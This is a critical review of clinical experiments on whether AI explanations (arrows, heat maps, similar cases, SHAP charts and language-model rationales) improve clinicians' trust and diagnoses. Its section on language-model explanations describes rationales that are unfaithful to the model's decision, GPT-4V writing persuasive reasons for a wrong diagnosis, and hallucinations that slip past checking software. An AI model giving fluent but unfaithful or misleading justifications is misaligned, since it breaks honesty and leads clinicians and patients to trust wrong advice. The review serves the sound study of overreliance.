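Everyone in the experiment saw some kind of explanation, so it cannot show whether the boxes helped or the examples hindered. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice* (Gaube et al., 2023) compared marked images with unmarked ones. Its 223 participants, 106 of them radiologists, received written findings and a diagnosis for each of eight X-rays. Four also had arrows pointing to the abnormality. The analysis covered six cases, because one X-ray was normal and a technical fault removed the arrows from another.

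Arrows raised accuracy by 5.7 percentage points among internal and emergency medicine physicians (p = 0.042) and by 3.4 points among radiologists (p = 0.12). The first group also rated the quality of the advice, including its trustworthiness, 0.24 points higher on a seven-point scale. Confidence hardly changed in either group.

The advice in this experiment was always right, so any physician who agreed with it got the diagnosis right. Arrows could have raised the score by helping physicians see the disease or by making them more willing to agree. Gaube and colleagues thought their participants would also have failed to dismiss wrong advice, as those in the 2021 experiment often had.

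Half of the participants believed that the advice came from a human radiologist. The paper's regression, read in the usual way, implies that arrows multiplied the odds of a correct diagnosis by 2.30 for these participants, but by only about 1.3 (2.30 × 0.57) for those who believed the advice came from AI. The difference was not significant, but it makes the result less certain for AI advice than the title suggests.

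A breast cancer experiment suggests the opposite. Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, asked 28 clinicians, mostly radiologists, to classify breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without help, then four sets of ten with increasingly detailed AI support, always in the same order. The figures below come from the paper's statistical model.

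| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Stated trust (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Suggested diagnosis | 73.6% | 3.03 |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 74.1% | 2.98 |
| Also the tumour's estimated location | 66.3% | 3.09 |
| Also low- and high-confidence areas | 66.8% | 2.89 |

Clinicians did better with any of this support than on their own. But they were significantly less accurate with either version that showed a location than with the suggested diagnosis alone. None of the differences in trust was significant. Clinicians found the most detailed version harder to understand and took about 55% longer with it.

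The fall in accuracy is hard to interpret. With ten images per condition, seven percentage points is less than one image per clinician. Clinicians saw the location late in a fixed order, when they may have been tired, and any difference in difficulty between the sets of images would also have affected the result. They agreed with the AI significantly less when they saw the most detailed version than when they saw the plain suggestion, but about as much when they saw the simpler version with a location. Accuracy fell in both cases, so greater reluctance to follow the AI does not fully explain the fall. Clinicians may have become worse at choosing which suggestions to follow, or the suggestions may have been worse.

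The markings may also have helped in one experiment and not the other because they came from different sources. Radiologists placed the arrows in the right spot for Gaube and colleagues, whereas Rezaeian and colleagues used a model's estimates of where the tumour was. Kayser and colleagues had found that heat maps lowered accuracy when the heat maps and the advice differed in correctness. The benefit of an expert's arrow therefore does not show that a real model's heat map would help.

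### Showing a similar case

A prototype model explains its output in the form "this looks like that". *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) adapted one such model, ProtoPNet, to estimate the age of a fetus from an ultrasound image of its head. Nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar estimated the age in 65 images, first without the model, then with its estimate, and finally with both the estimate and an explanation. The stages were at least a day apart. The explanation showed parts of training images with known fetal ages, along with heat maps of the areas the model rated as similar.

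| | Alone | With estimate | With estimate and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Answers within the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |
| Confidence in own answers (1 to 5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |

The estimates alone produced a large and significant improvement (p = 0.008). The explanations had no significant effect on error, reliance or stated trust, but confidence rose slightly (p = 0.014). People may have become more confident because they were doing the task for the third time.

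The paper tested the last drop in error as if different people had taken part in the two stages (p = 0.6). A paired test on the change the paper lists for each person gives a p-value of about 0.35, with a 95% confidence interval from 4.5 days better with explanations to 1.7 days worse. The drop is still not significant, but a study of ten people could easily miss a useful improvement.

Individual results varied widely. One participant said the explanations had improved their trust. With explanations, this person's share of answers within the model's range rose from 49% to 98%, and their error fell by 7.1 days. Another participant wrote that the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought". This person's share fell from 97% to 69%, and their error rose by 4.4 days. A third participant's error rose by 4.6 days.

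The model's average error was 9.4 days, compared with 23.5 for the clinicians without its help, so most people would have gained by moving closer to its estimates. The participants who called the explanations helpful also improved the most (a correlation of 0.74). Nicolson and colleagues suggest that people knew when the explanations were helping them, but these participants may just have relied more on a model that was better than they were. With a worse model, the same reliance could have increased their errors.

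The format was also unfamiliar to sonographers, who normally work out a fetus's age by measuring structures such as the head, not by judging how old the fetus looks. One participant complained that the heat maps and boxes "often bore no relationship to the test image". Another saw no need for an explanation if the algorithm had been proven accurate. After the study, participants were less comfortable with using such software in their own practice (3.5 on a five-point scale, down from 4.3).

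### Naming the features

Dermatologists have names for the signs that separate melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, from a harmless mole. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) trained a classifier to recognise these signs, such as grey patterns or black dots near the edge. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of them. Its explanation names the signs it found and outlines where they are.

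In the study, 116 clinicians diagnosed magnified photographs of skin lesions, first alone, then with the program's diagnosis, and finally with its explanation as well. Balanced accuracy, which averages the share of melanomas and the share of moles identified correctly, rose from 66.2% to 72.3% with the diagnosis. With the explanation it reached 73.2%, which was not a significant further gain (p = 0.34).

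The paper reports that stated trust rose by an average of 17.5% and clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12.3%. On the ten-point scales, however, average trust rose only from 6.72 to 6.95, and confidence from 7.52 to 7.78. The larger figures probably come from averaging the percentage change for each image. By that method, a rise from 4 to 8 counts as +100% and a fall from 8 to 4 as −50%, so the two average to +25% even though the average rating is unchanged.

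Trust was linked much more strongly to whether the program agreed with the clinician than to whether it gave an explanation. Average trust was 7.55 when they agreed and 4.80 when they did not. Among melanoma diagnoses on which they agreed, trust was somewhat higher when the program named the same signs as the clinician (a correlation of 0.23), which is consistent with the idea that alignment raises trust. For moles, the correlation was slightly negative. The program's most common reason for calling a lesion a mole was that it was a "melanoma simulator", a description many clinicians did not accept.

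Clinicians also relied on the program slightly more when they saw explanations, agreeing with 79.5% of its diagnoses compared with 77.1% before. For wrong diagnoses, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%, but the confidence interval for the change ranges from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9.

A follow-up did find a gain in accuracy. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 76 dermatologists while they diagnosed 16 lesions, first with only the program's diagnosis and then with an explanation too. Balanced accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% with the explanation (p = 0.013), or about one extra correct answer for every two dermatologists. Performance improved for 34 dermatologists, worsened for 20 and stayed the same for 22.

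The researchers suggested several reasons for the different results: the newer classifier was more accurate, it showed only its most confident explanation, and participants no longer had to rate their trust and confidence. But the gains of 0.9 and 2.8 points may not really differ, since a gap that large would arise by chance roughly one time in five. In both studies, participants always saw the explanations last, so some of the gain may come from looking at the same lesions again.

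Eye tracking provided no evidence that explanations reduced dermatologists' effort. Without explanations, their eyes stopped at an average of 14.2 places on the screen when they agreed with the program and 19.6 when they disagreed. With explanations, the averages rose to 16.7 and 22.7. The explanations also added material to the screen, so the increase does not necessarily mean that dermatologists found the task harder.

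For patient records, the most common equivalent is a SHAP chart, which lists features with their weights. Clinicians may like the chart without knowing what it measures. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of cardiovascular professionals, many participants found that SHAP explanations matched their clinical experience, and they liked the bars and colours. But one said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", and several needed help with the axes.

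*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) tested whether a clinical interpretation adds anything to the SHAP chart. The 63 surgeons and physicians had all prescribed blood products before operations. They made decisions about written cases before and after seeing a program's advice, using three versions of the program in varying order. The scores below for trust and weight of advice are averages across faculty, fellows and residents, weighted by group size.

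| | Result alone | Result and SHAP chart | Result, chart and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Stated trust (questionnaire total) | 25.7 | 28.9 | 31.0 |
| Ease of use (0 to 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Here the explanation increased both stated trust and reliance, but none of these measures shows whether the decisions were correct. The version with the interpretation also included the chart, so it gave clinicians more information as well as a different format. Testing the interpretation without the chart would show whether the chart adds anything.

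*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tried to separate the effects of content and format in a study of members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood and trusted Occlusion-1 explanations more than SHAP explanations. Once the researchers took format into account, only the text version of Occlusion-1 scored higher than the SHAP chart, which suggests that people mainly preferred text. A hospital that compares a method that produces sentences with one that produces charts could likewise mistake a preference for the format for a preference for the method.

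### Clinical experience

The 2023 paper by Gaube and colleagues offers only thin evidence that explanations help less experienced clinicians most. Its title reflects that idea, which is plausible because these clinicians have more to learn from explanations. The gain was significant for physicians in internal and emergency medicine and not for radiologists, but the two gains were similar, at 5.7 and 3.4 points. If both groups had benefited equally, a gap at least that large would still arise about half the time. Radiologists also had less room to improve, and arrows seemed to help them too on the hardest case.

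Prinster and colleagues found that when the advice was right, boxes worked better than examples for radiologists only if the tool's reported confidence was low, and for other physicians only if it was high. They suggested that non-radiologists are easily swayed by advice shown with high confidence and a clear box, while radiologists are especially sceptical of advice shown with low confidence and an example. But at high confidence the boxes were also tighter and the examples more typical, so either the confidence figure or the explanations themselves could have caused the pattern.

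Expertise had a clearer effect on how physicians judged the advice. On a scale from −4 to 4, radiologists rated correct advice as 1.23 points more useful than incorrect advice, while the difference was 0.39 points for the other physicians. Knowing the task seems to help people notice a bad suggestion, whatever the format of the explanation.

The two dermatology studies differ on whether experience affects how much clinicians gain from explanations. In the 2024 study by Chanda and colleagues, clinicians who were more involved in dermoscopy, the examination of skin under magnification, gained slightly more from explanations (a correlation of 0.2). Those who rarely used it did best with the diagnosis alone and lost the most accuracy when explanations were added. Clinicians who do not know what "pseudopods at the lesion margin" look like may get little from a program that reports them. In 2025,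 Chanda and colleagues found no relationship (−0.08), but they measured experience in years as a dermatologist. Someone can practise for many years without using dermoscopy much, so familiarity with the vocabulary may matter more than seniority.

Seniority seemed to matter in the study of blood products. When shown the result alone, the 11 faculty members had a lower weight of advice than the 43 residents (0.34 versus 0.51), but both groups reached 0.73 when a clinical interpretation was added. Specialty also made a difference, since the weight rose only from 0.48 to 0.58 in surgical departments, which was not significant. These groups are small, and the lower faculty figure for the result alone could be due to chance.

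Neither Nicolson and colleagues' ultrasound study nor Rezaeian and colleagues' breast cancer study found that experience predicted how clinicians performed. In the breast cancer study, more experienced clinicians said they were more familiar with AI, but their trust, agreement and accuracy were not significantly different. The ultrasound study had only ten participants, so it could have detected only a very strong relationship.

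### Which differences hold across studies

The most consistent result is that the prediction itself helps more than the explanation. In the 2024 melanoma study, the diagnosis added 6.1 points to accuracy and the explanation added 0.9. In the ultrasound study, the estimate reduced error by 7.8 days and the explanation reduced it by 1.4. In the breast cancer study, clinicians did best with a plain diagnosis or with probabilities. All three studies always presented the explanations last, so practice would tend to favour them. But fatigue would work against them, and once the prediction has corrected the easier mistakes, an explanation has fewer left to correct.

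The effects of adding explanations are less consistent. The table covers the studies that compared advice with and without explanations. A dash means that the researchers did not compare that outcome.

| Study | Explanation | Stated trust | Reliance | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaube and colleagues, 2023 | Arrows | Higher for non-radiologists | Higher for non-radiologists | Same as reliance, since all advice was right |
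| Chanda and colleagues, 2024 | Named signs and outlines | Higher | Slightly higher | No clear change |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2025 | Named signs and outlines | – | – | Higher |
| Nicolson and colleagues, 2025 | Similar cases with heat maps | No clear change | No clear change | No clear change |
| *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations*, 2025 | SHAP chart with interpretation | Higher | Higher | – |
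| Rezaeian and colleagues, 2024 | Tumour location | No clear change | Lower only with the most detailed version | Lower |

A rise in stated trust is poor evidence of better diagnosis. In the 2024 melanoma study, trust rose but accuracy did not clearly improve. In the breast cancer study, accuracy fell with no clear change in trust. The formats that raised trust used clinical vocabulary or pointed to a place an expert had chosen, while the unfamiliar ultrasound prototypes did not. This is consistent with the earlier evidence on alignment, but differences in the studies' tasks, models and participants could also explain it.

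No format has a proven advantage across these studies. The evidence favoring boxes over typical examples comes from one experiment with many physicians but only eight X-rays and handmade explanations. The evidence for adding a clinical interpretation to SHAP comes from 63 clinicians. None of the studies compared heat maps, similar cases and feature lists for the same patients. *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* compared SHAP with two other explanation methods for predictions of which COVID-19 patients need hospital care, but it asked only ten clinicians for their views. *A Survey on Human-Centered Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2025) reviewed 31 evaluations and found that most relied on small groups of clinicians.

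The gap matters most when the program's advice is wrong. In those cases, physicians shown boxes were 2.5 points less accurate than those shown examples. Clinicians shown named signs agreed with 4.8 points more of the program's wrong diagnoses than they had without them. Both results suggest overreliance, but either could be due to chance. If the true effect is 4.8 points, a study with the same design as the 2024 melanoma experiment would need about 380 clinicians, more than three times as many as that experiment had, for an 80% chance of detecting it.

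## Explanations written by language models

A feature list leaves the clinician to work out how the features together support a diagnosis. A large language model can write out that argument. The model is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, so it can fluently continue almost any passage, including one that has to justify a diagnosis. Researchers often call these written explanations rationales.

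### Reasons generated as text

LIME, SHAP and Grad-CAM can produce poor explanations, but all three base them on measurements of the classifier. A language model can write a rationale for a diagnosis without any such measurement. It produces plausible text, and nothing in that process ensures that the stated reasons are the ones behind the diagnosis.

The gap between an explanation and how the diagnosis was actually made is widest when one program makes the diagnosis and another explains it. In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers to diagnose skin conditions and used GPT-4V, a language model that also accepts images, to write the explanations. They gave GPT-4V the photograph and the classifier's diagnosis, but no information about how the classifier had reached it. They told GPT-4V to explain the diagnosis in short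 bullet points and to list only criteria it was certain of. Since both programs worked from the same photograph, GPT-4V might still name a feature that the classifier had used, but nobody could tell from the text whether it had.

In one case the classifier mistook an unusual but harmless mole for melanoma. GPT-4V then listed standard signs of melanoma, including that one half of the mole did not match the other. Xu and colleagues found that such texts rarely contained invented signs, but often included signs that were only partly present or hard to see. If the classifier's output had been "mole", the same instructions would presumably have produced reasons for that diagnosis.

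A language model generates each word from the words before it, so when it writes both a diagnosis and the reasons for it, the reasons can influence the diagnosis only if they come first. In chain-of-thought prompting, the user asks the model to write out its steps, ideally before it gives the answer. But the example in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, by Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, starts with the diagnosis, a melanoma of the eye that had spread, and then lists the findings that support it, which makes these steps a post hoc explanation.

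One step in the example is headed "Pathological Confirmation" and notes that surgeons had removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue. The diagnosis was right, but the case description gives no tissue results to confirm it.

Even reasons that a model writes before its answer may omit what decided that answer. Suppose that a model has learned to associate asthma with a lower risk of dying from pneumonia, and writes that a patient with asthma is at low risk because her blood pressure and oxygen level are normal. To test this rationale, a researcher could delete the asthma from her record and ask again. If the predicted risk rose, asthma had affected the first prediction and the rationale had omitted it.

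Spitzer and colleagues mention earlier evidence that language models' explanations can be unfaithful to the model's decision, which makes them little help in checking its reasoning. In their own experiments, both they and Xu and colleagues rated whether the explanations were correct but did not measure whether they were faithful.

A rationale can also read just as well when the answer is wrong, which may be why written reasons made wrong advice more persuasive in experiments by Khanna and colleagues and by Kayser and colleagues.

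### Lay people and physicians diagnosing skin conditions

Xu and colleagues published their experiments in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026. They randomly assigned each participant to written explanations or one of three other formats: the classifier's prediction and confidence alone, the prediction and confidence with a Grad-CAM heat map, or the prediction and confidence with three similar images from the training data.

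In the first experiment, 623 lay participants judged whether skin photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Each saw 12 photographs, ten of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Participants were right 69.7% of the time without the classifier and 75.8% with it. The table shows the change in percentage points for each format.

| What lay participants saw | All photographs | AI right | AI wrong |
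|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Formats that helped more when the classifier was right also did more harm when it was wrong. This is what one would expect if explanations made people follow the classifier more often without helping them tell when it was wrong. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between formats, but when the classifier was wrong, written explanations reduced accuracy significantly more than the prediction alone did (p = 0.035).

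Compared with the prediction alone, written explanations added 4.8 points when the classifier was right and subtracted 6.5 when it was wrong. If those effects held for other classifiers, they would cancel out at a classifier accuracy of about 58% (6.5/11.3). Written explanations had a net benefit here because the classifier was right 83% of the time.

Three dermatologists rated every explanation for correctness and for how well it supported a diagnosis. Written explanations had the clearest advantage when those ratings were low. When the classifier was right but the explanation was poor, people who read text gained 11.7 points more than people who saw heat maps and 9.2 points more than people who saw similar images. Lay readers apparently found a poor paragraph more convincing than a poor heat map. Written explanations also weakened the link between people's confidence and their accuracy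 after wrong predictions.

In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians had a much harder task. They typed up to three possible diagnoses for each photograph, which could show any of 34 skin conditions. Without help, their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time. The classifier's predictions raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong predictions barely changed the physicians' accuracy in any format, and none of these changes was significant.

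The physicians' accuracy started too low to be a good measure of the resilience that Xu and colleagues attribute to them. Suppose a photograph shows pityriasis rosea, a common rash. A physician first writes "eczema", then changes her answer to Lyme disease after the classifier wrongly suggests it. She has followed wrong advice, but her accuracy is the same because both answers were wrong. Each format had about 38 physicians, who saw an average of 2.5 wrong predictions each, or about 96 in total. If these photographs were as hard as the rest, the physician's first answer was right in only about 11 of the 96 cases, and only in those could wrong advice lower accuracy.

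The physicians also made little use of the classifier's correct advice. The classifier was right on about 79% of the photographs they saw, but even with its help, their first diagnosis was right on only about 33%. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60% of the time, so many of them seem to have listed the classifier's suggestion second or third. Such caution reduces the benefit of the classifier, though it also protects patients from its wrong suggestions.

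Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* (MIT News) that clinicians did best when they saw only the prediction. Their accuracy rose by 25.8 points with the prediction alone and by 17.7 points with written explanations, the smallest gain of the four formats. But the 8.1-point difference was not significant (p = 0.268), and its 95% confidence interval runs from 20.7 points worse with written explanations to 4.4 points better. The experiment therefore gives no good reason to think that written explanations improve clinicians' diagnoses, but it does not show that they make diagnoses worse.

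The written explanations may also have helped physicians recognize when they were likely to be wrong. The correlation between their confidence and their accuracy was 0.49 with the explanations, compared with 0.08 without AI. Physicians who can judge their own accuracy are better able to decide when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

The preprint also reports on 320 medical students who did the same task as the physicians. Neither the preprint's abstract nor the journal's mentions them, but 320 students diagnosing 12 photographs twice is consistent with the 7,680 diagnoses reported. The share of "deferential" participants was 6.7 points higher among students than physicians (95% confidence interval 0.4 to 13.0). *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article on the study, concludes that resilience rises directly with clinical experience.

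This conclusion depends on how Xu and colleagues defined "deferential". They applied the word to participants who were right only on photographs that the classifier also got right. A student who ignored the classifier but knew too little to diagnose the other photographs would also count as deferential. Some of the difference between students and physicians may therefore reflect knowledge rather than deference. The same problem affects the finding that deferential participants had done worse without AI.

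Other evidence suggests that fluent but mistaken advice can mislead physicians. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* summarises a trial in which 44 physicians, all of whom had completed a 20-hour course on AI, worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT. Those who received suggestions with deliberate, clinically significant errors scored lower on diagnostic reasoning than those who received error-free suggestions.

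The researchers in the skin study also showed physicians photographs chosen so that the classifier would be right about 79% of the time. In their full test data, its balanced accuracy on the four diseases of main interest was 47.8%. A practice that used this classifier would see far more wrong suggestions than the physicians did, and GPT-4V could support each one with a list of reasons.

The abstract of the journal version, *Divergent impacts of explainable AI for dermatological diagnosis* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), describes the physicians almost exactly as the preprint's does: they were resilient and benefited whether or not the AI was accurate. The preprint's results support the resilience only with the reservations above, and they show no significant benefit from wrong predictions. The abstracts differ more on the effect of showing the AI's diagnosis before people form their own.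 The preprint's abstract says this led to worse outcomes in both groups when the AI was wrong, while the journal's says only that it "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stick to the first answer one sees. The weaker wording fits the data better, because the order made no significant difference to final accuracy in either group.

### Radiologists and three kinds of written advice

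In 2026, Spitzer and colleagues tested rationales with 101 US radiologists, who each diagnosed 20 real cases from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image. The radiologists typed their own diagnoses. One randomly chosen group worked without AI, and the other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats.

The first format was GPT-4's standard answer, a single diagnosis with at most a brief explanation. The second was a differential diagnosis, which listed five possible diseases in order of likelihood with a short justification for each. The third was a single diagnosis with a chain-of-thought explanation. The last two columns show how often the radiologists gave GPT-4's diagnosis when it was wrong and when it was right. Where a cell has two figures, the first is for cases with a correct explanation and the second for cases with an incorrect one.

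| Format | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI, in points (95% confidence interval) | Agreement with wrong diagnosis | Agreement with right diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 25.0%, 30.6% | 90.1%, 81.2% |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first on list) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 63.3%, 80.0% | 87.7%, 75.0% |
| Chain of thought | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 30.4% (all incorrect) | 90.8%, 94.0% |

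Radiologists who saw chain-of-thought explanations were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw the standard answer (p = 0.040). This seems to conflict with the result for primary care physicians, who gained least from written explanations.

However, the prompt changed the diagnoses as well as the explanations. GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with chain-of-thought prompting and on 15 with the standard prompt, so a radiologist who copied every diagnosis would have scored five percentage points higher with the chain of thought. After Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this difference, radiologists' odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain of thought as with the standard answer.

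Spitzer and colleagues also looked only at cases where the three formats were equally correct. Radiologists were right on 94.0% of these with the chain of thought, 95.8% with five diagnoses, 89.6% with the standard answer and 77.6% without AI. The chain of thought no longer had a significant advantage. They point out that this comparison leaves out the cases in which the AI's help made the most difference. It also shrinks an already small set of 20 cases.

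The standard answers averaged 63 words, against 189 for the chain-of-thought answers, and the printed example of a standard answer includes reasons for its diagnosis. The experiment therefore compares short explanations with long ones more than it compares explanations with no explanation.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps physicians to identify and correct the model's errors. The table supports this only in comparison with the list of five. With the chain of thought, radiologists followed about 30% of wrong diagnoses, no fewer than with the standard answer, but they accepted more of the correct ones. GPT-4 was wrong on only four cases in the chain-of-thought format, so comparisons of how often radiologists followed wrong diagnoses depend heavily on which cases those were.

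The list of five did worst, although it resembles what doctors write themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of named options looks complete, so doctors are less likely to think of a disease that is missing from it.

The last column of the table also covers poor explanations for correct predictions. With the standard answer and the list of five, radiologists accepted a correct diagnosis less often when the explanation was incorrect, by 8.9 and 12.7 points respectively. With the chain of thought, they accepted it slightly more often when the explanation was incorrect. They may have overlooked the mistake in a long text, or the diagnosis may have been obvious in those cases. The researchers did not assign the incorrect explanations at random, so the figures can't separate these possibilities.

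### Evidence that a clinician can check

To learn why a model gave an answer, a doctor would need access to the model's computation, which a rationale does not give her. But she can often check whether the answer is right for her patient without knowing anything about the model. If a program recommends a drug and links to the guideline that recommends it, she can read the guideline, which is equally good evidence whether or not the model used it. Even a perfectly faithful heat map of a metal token only shows her how the classifier reached "pneumonia", so she still has to look at the lungs to check the diagnosis.

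Atomic fact-checking applies this idea to treatment advice. The software splits a recommendation into small claims and links each to a passage in a guideline. For example, it might split advice on lung cancer into the claims that the tumour is stage III, that the guideline recommends chemotherapy with radiotherapy at that stage, and that cisplatin is a suitable drug. A doctor could check the first claim in the patient's record and the other two in the guideline.

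*Atomic Fact-Checking Increases Clinician Trust in Large Language Model Recommendations* (Adams, Marx and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised trial in which 356 clinicians gave 7,476 ratings of their trust in cancer treatment advice. Fact-checking raised the share of clinicians expressing trust from 26.9% to 66.5%. Average trust was almost a full standard deviation higher with fact-checking (an effect size of 0.94), while more traditional ways of making the advice transparent had effect sizes of 0.25 to 0.50.

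This is a large increase in stated trust, but the figures combine right and wrong recommendations, so they cannot show that the additional trust was warranted. Suppose 90 of 100 recommendations are right and trust rises equally for all of them. Clinicians would then trust about 60 of the right ones instead of 24, and about seven of the wrong ones instead of three. The second change is harmful, but it still raises the overall trust rating. If the links help clinicians judge the advice, trust in the wrong recommendations should stay low or fall.

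The checking software also misses some hallucinations, the false statements that language models make up. Peeken (2025) reported that it detected up to 50% of them, so at least half would remain in the text. A clinician who knew that software had checked every claim might be less suspicious of the false ones that remained.

Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, measured physicians' decisions instead of trust ratings. They built CORA, a program that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and has a language model write an answer with links to its sources. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 multiple-choice questions. They first answered alone, then read CORA's answer and its sources, judged whether each source supported that answer, and could then change their own.

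Accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. The next table covers the decisions in which following or rejecting CORA's answer would change the result.

| | At least one source judged supportive | No source judged supportive |
|---|---|---|
| CORA right, physician wrong at first: switched to CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 17 of 50 (34.0%) |
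| CORA wrong, physician right at first: kept own answer | 8 of 23 (34.8%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

The right-hand column shows the benefit of evidence that readers can check. Physicians almost always kept their own answer when they found no support for a wrong one, but about two-thirds of them abandoned a right answer when they saw support for a wrong one.

They reasonably gave weight to the sources. Three physicians rated the sources for 192 questions, and CORA was right 92.9% of the time when most of them saw support, compared with 65.8% when most did not. But these percentages work out to 24 wrong answers, 11 of which came with a source that most raters considered supportive, so checking the sources would have missed nearly half of the errors.

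The study does not prove that the sources caused the physicians to change their minds, because no one saw CORA's answer without its sources. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have read the sources more generously, although the instructions told them to judge the support separately from the answer. The figures for wrong advice come from only 48 decisions.

A source can be accurate and relevant and still support a wrong answer. In the lung cancer example, the guideline might really recommend cisplatin with radiotherapy at stage III. But if the patient has severe kidney disease, cisplatin could be dangerous for her. If the advice leaves out this danger, the doctor could click on every claim about the guideline, find each one supported, and still miss the error.

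Some developers try to make such gaps visible. *Accountable AI with Grounded, Faithful, Consistent, Actionable Rationales* (2026) describes VERDICT, a program that judges whether a patient qualifies for a clinical trial. Clinicians rated whether each claim in its rationales traced back to the patient's record or a stated assumption, and whether the rationales identified missing information and facts that would change the decision. In 32 blinded comparisons with two other programs, they preferred VERDICT's rationale 24 times and the other program's three times, with five ties. The comparisons did not test whether clinicians made better decisions with VERDICT's rationales.

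Evidence is not always available. On a set of 4,855 dermatology questions, CORA found what it classed as sufficient evidence within three searches for only 45.5%. Clinicians also may not take in the evidence they receive. Hussain (2024) gave physicians simulated trial results and a model's predictions for 12 invented patients with multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, in *Evaluating Physician-AI Interaction for Cancer Management*. The physicians rated the model as more reliable after reading about its quality, but most could not describe how the developers had validated it.

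## Whether clinicians should be given explanations

Explanations have raised clinicians' trust in some experiments and lowered it or left it unchanged in others. Many of the experiments were small. Several reviews have counted results to look for an overall pattern.

### Counting studies of trust

Rosenbacke and colleagues searched for studies in March 2023 and kept ten of 778 articles. Ud Din and colleagues covered medical imaging up to November 2025, and 33 of the studies they included explicitly measured trust or confidence. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) covered all of medicine but left out studies with fewer than 30 participants. Ten of its included studies measured how explanations changed attitudes such as trust.

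| Review | Studies | Trust rose | Mixed | No clear change | Trust fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenbacke and colleagues | 10 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| Ud Din and colleagues | 33 | 24 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Jackson and colleagues | 10 | 4 | – | 3 | 3 |

Trust fell in only one study in the imaging review. Its ten radiologists were reading prostate scans, and they lost trust because the explanations located lesions poorly. Trust rose in 73% of the imaging studies but in only 40% of the larger studies that Jackson and colleagues counted. Small samples may account for part of this gap. In the imaging review as a whole, 65% of studies had ten clinicians or fewer, and the reviewers rated about 60% at high risk of bias. But the reviews also cover different fields and define trust differently.

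The table's categories are less firm than they look. One of the five increases that Rosenbacke and colleagues counted comes from a survey of 295 physicians in Taiwan, in which those who found AI results more explainable were also more willing to trust them. This is only an association, so explanations may not have caused the greater willingness to trust. Another of the five studies did not clearly report how many clinicians took part. The "no clear change" column includes the X-ray experiment by Gaube and colleagues, although non-radiologists rated the advice slightly higher when it had arrows.

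Even a perfect count of increases in trust could not show whether the extra trust was deserved. Suppose a classifier is right about 80 of 100 patients, and a doctor without explanations trusts 60 of its answers, 48 right and 12 wrong. She might trust 60 right answers and 15 wrong ones if given heat maps, or 72 right and three wrong if given written reasons. A reviewer would record an increase from 60 to 75 trusted answers in both cases, but only the written reasons would make her better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A fall in trust can also be an improvement, for instance if she still trusted the 48 right answers but none of the wrong ones.

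Jackson and colleagues recorded a fall in trust in three studies. In two of them, trust fell when the explanation accompanied wrong advice, which is what a hospital would want. Rosenbacke and colleagues noted that none of the ten studies they reviewed tried to find out what level of trust would be right. One of the ten, on chemotherapy prescriptions, found that clinicians accepted more recommendations when they saw explanations but did not get better at spotting the incorrect ones.

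### Counting studies of decisions

Reviews of clinicians' decisions are more informative. Ud Din and colleagues found that 23 of 34 studies reported better decisions, but some of these studies compared clinicians who had both a prediction and an explanation with clinicians who had neither, so the prediction may have produced the whole gain. In one study that the review lists as positive, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a saliency map. The gain from adding the map was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the neurosurgeons made after seeing the maps were mistakes.

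Jackson and colleagues found less benefit in their larger studies. Of 13 studies that measured performance, five found an improvement with explanations, six found no effect and two found a decline. In three studies, explanations made clinicians more likely to accept wrong advice.

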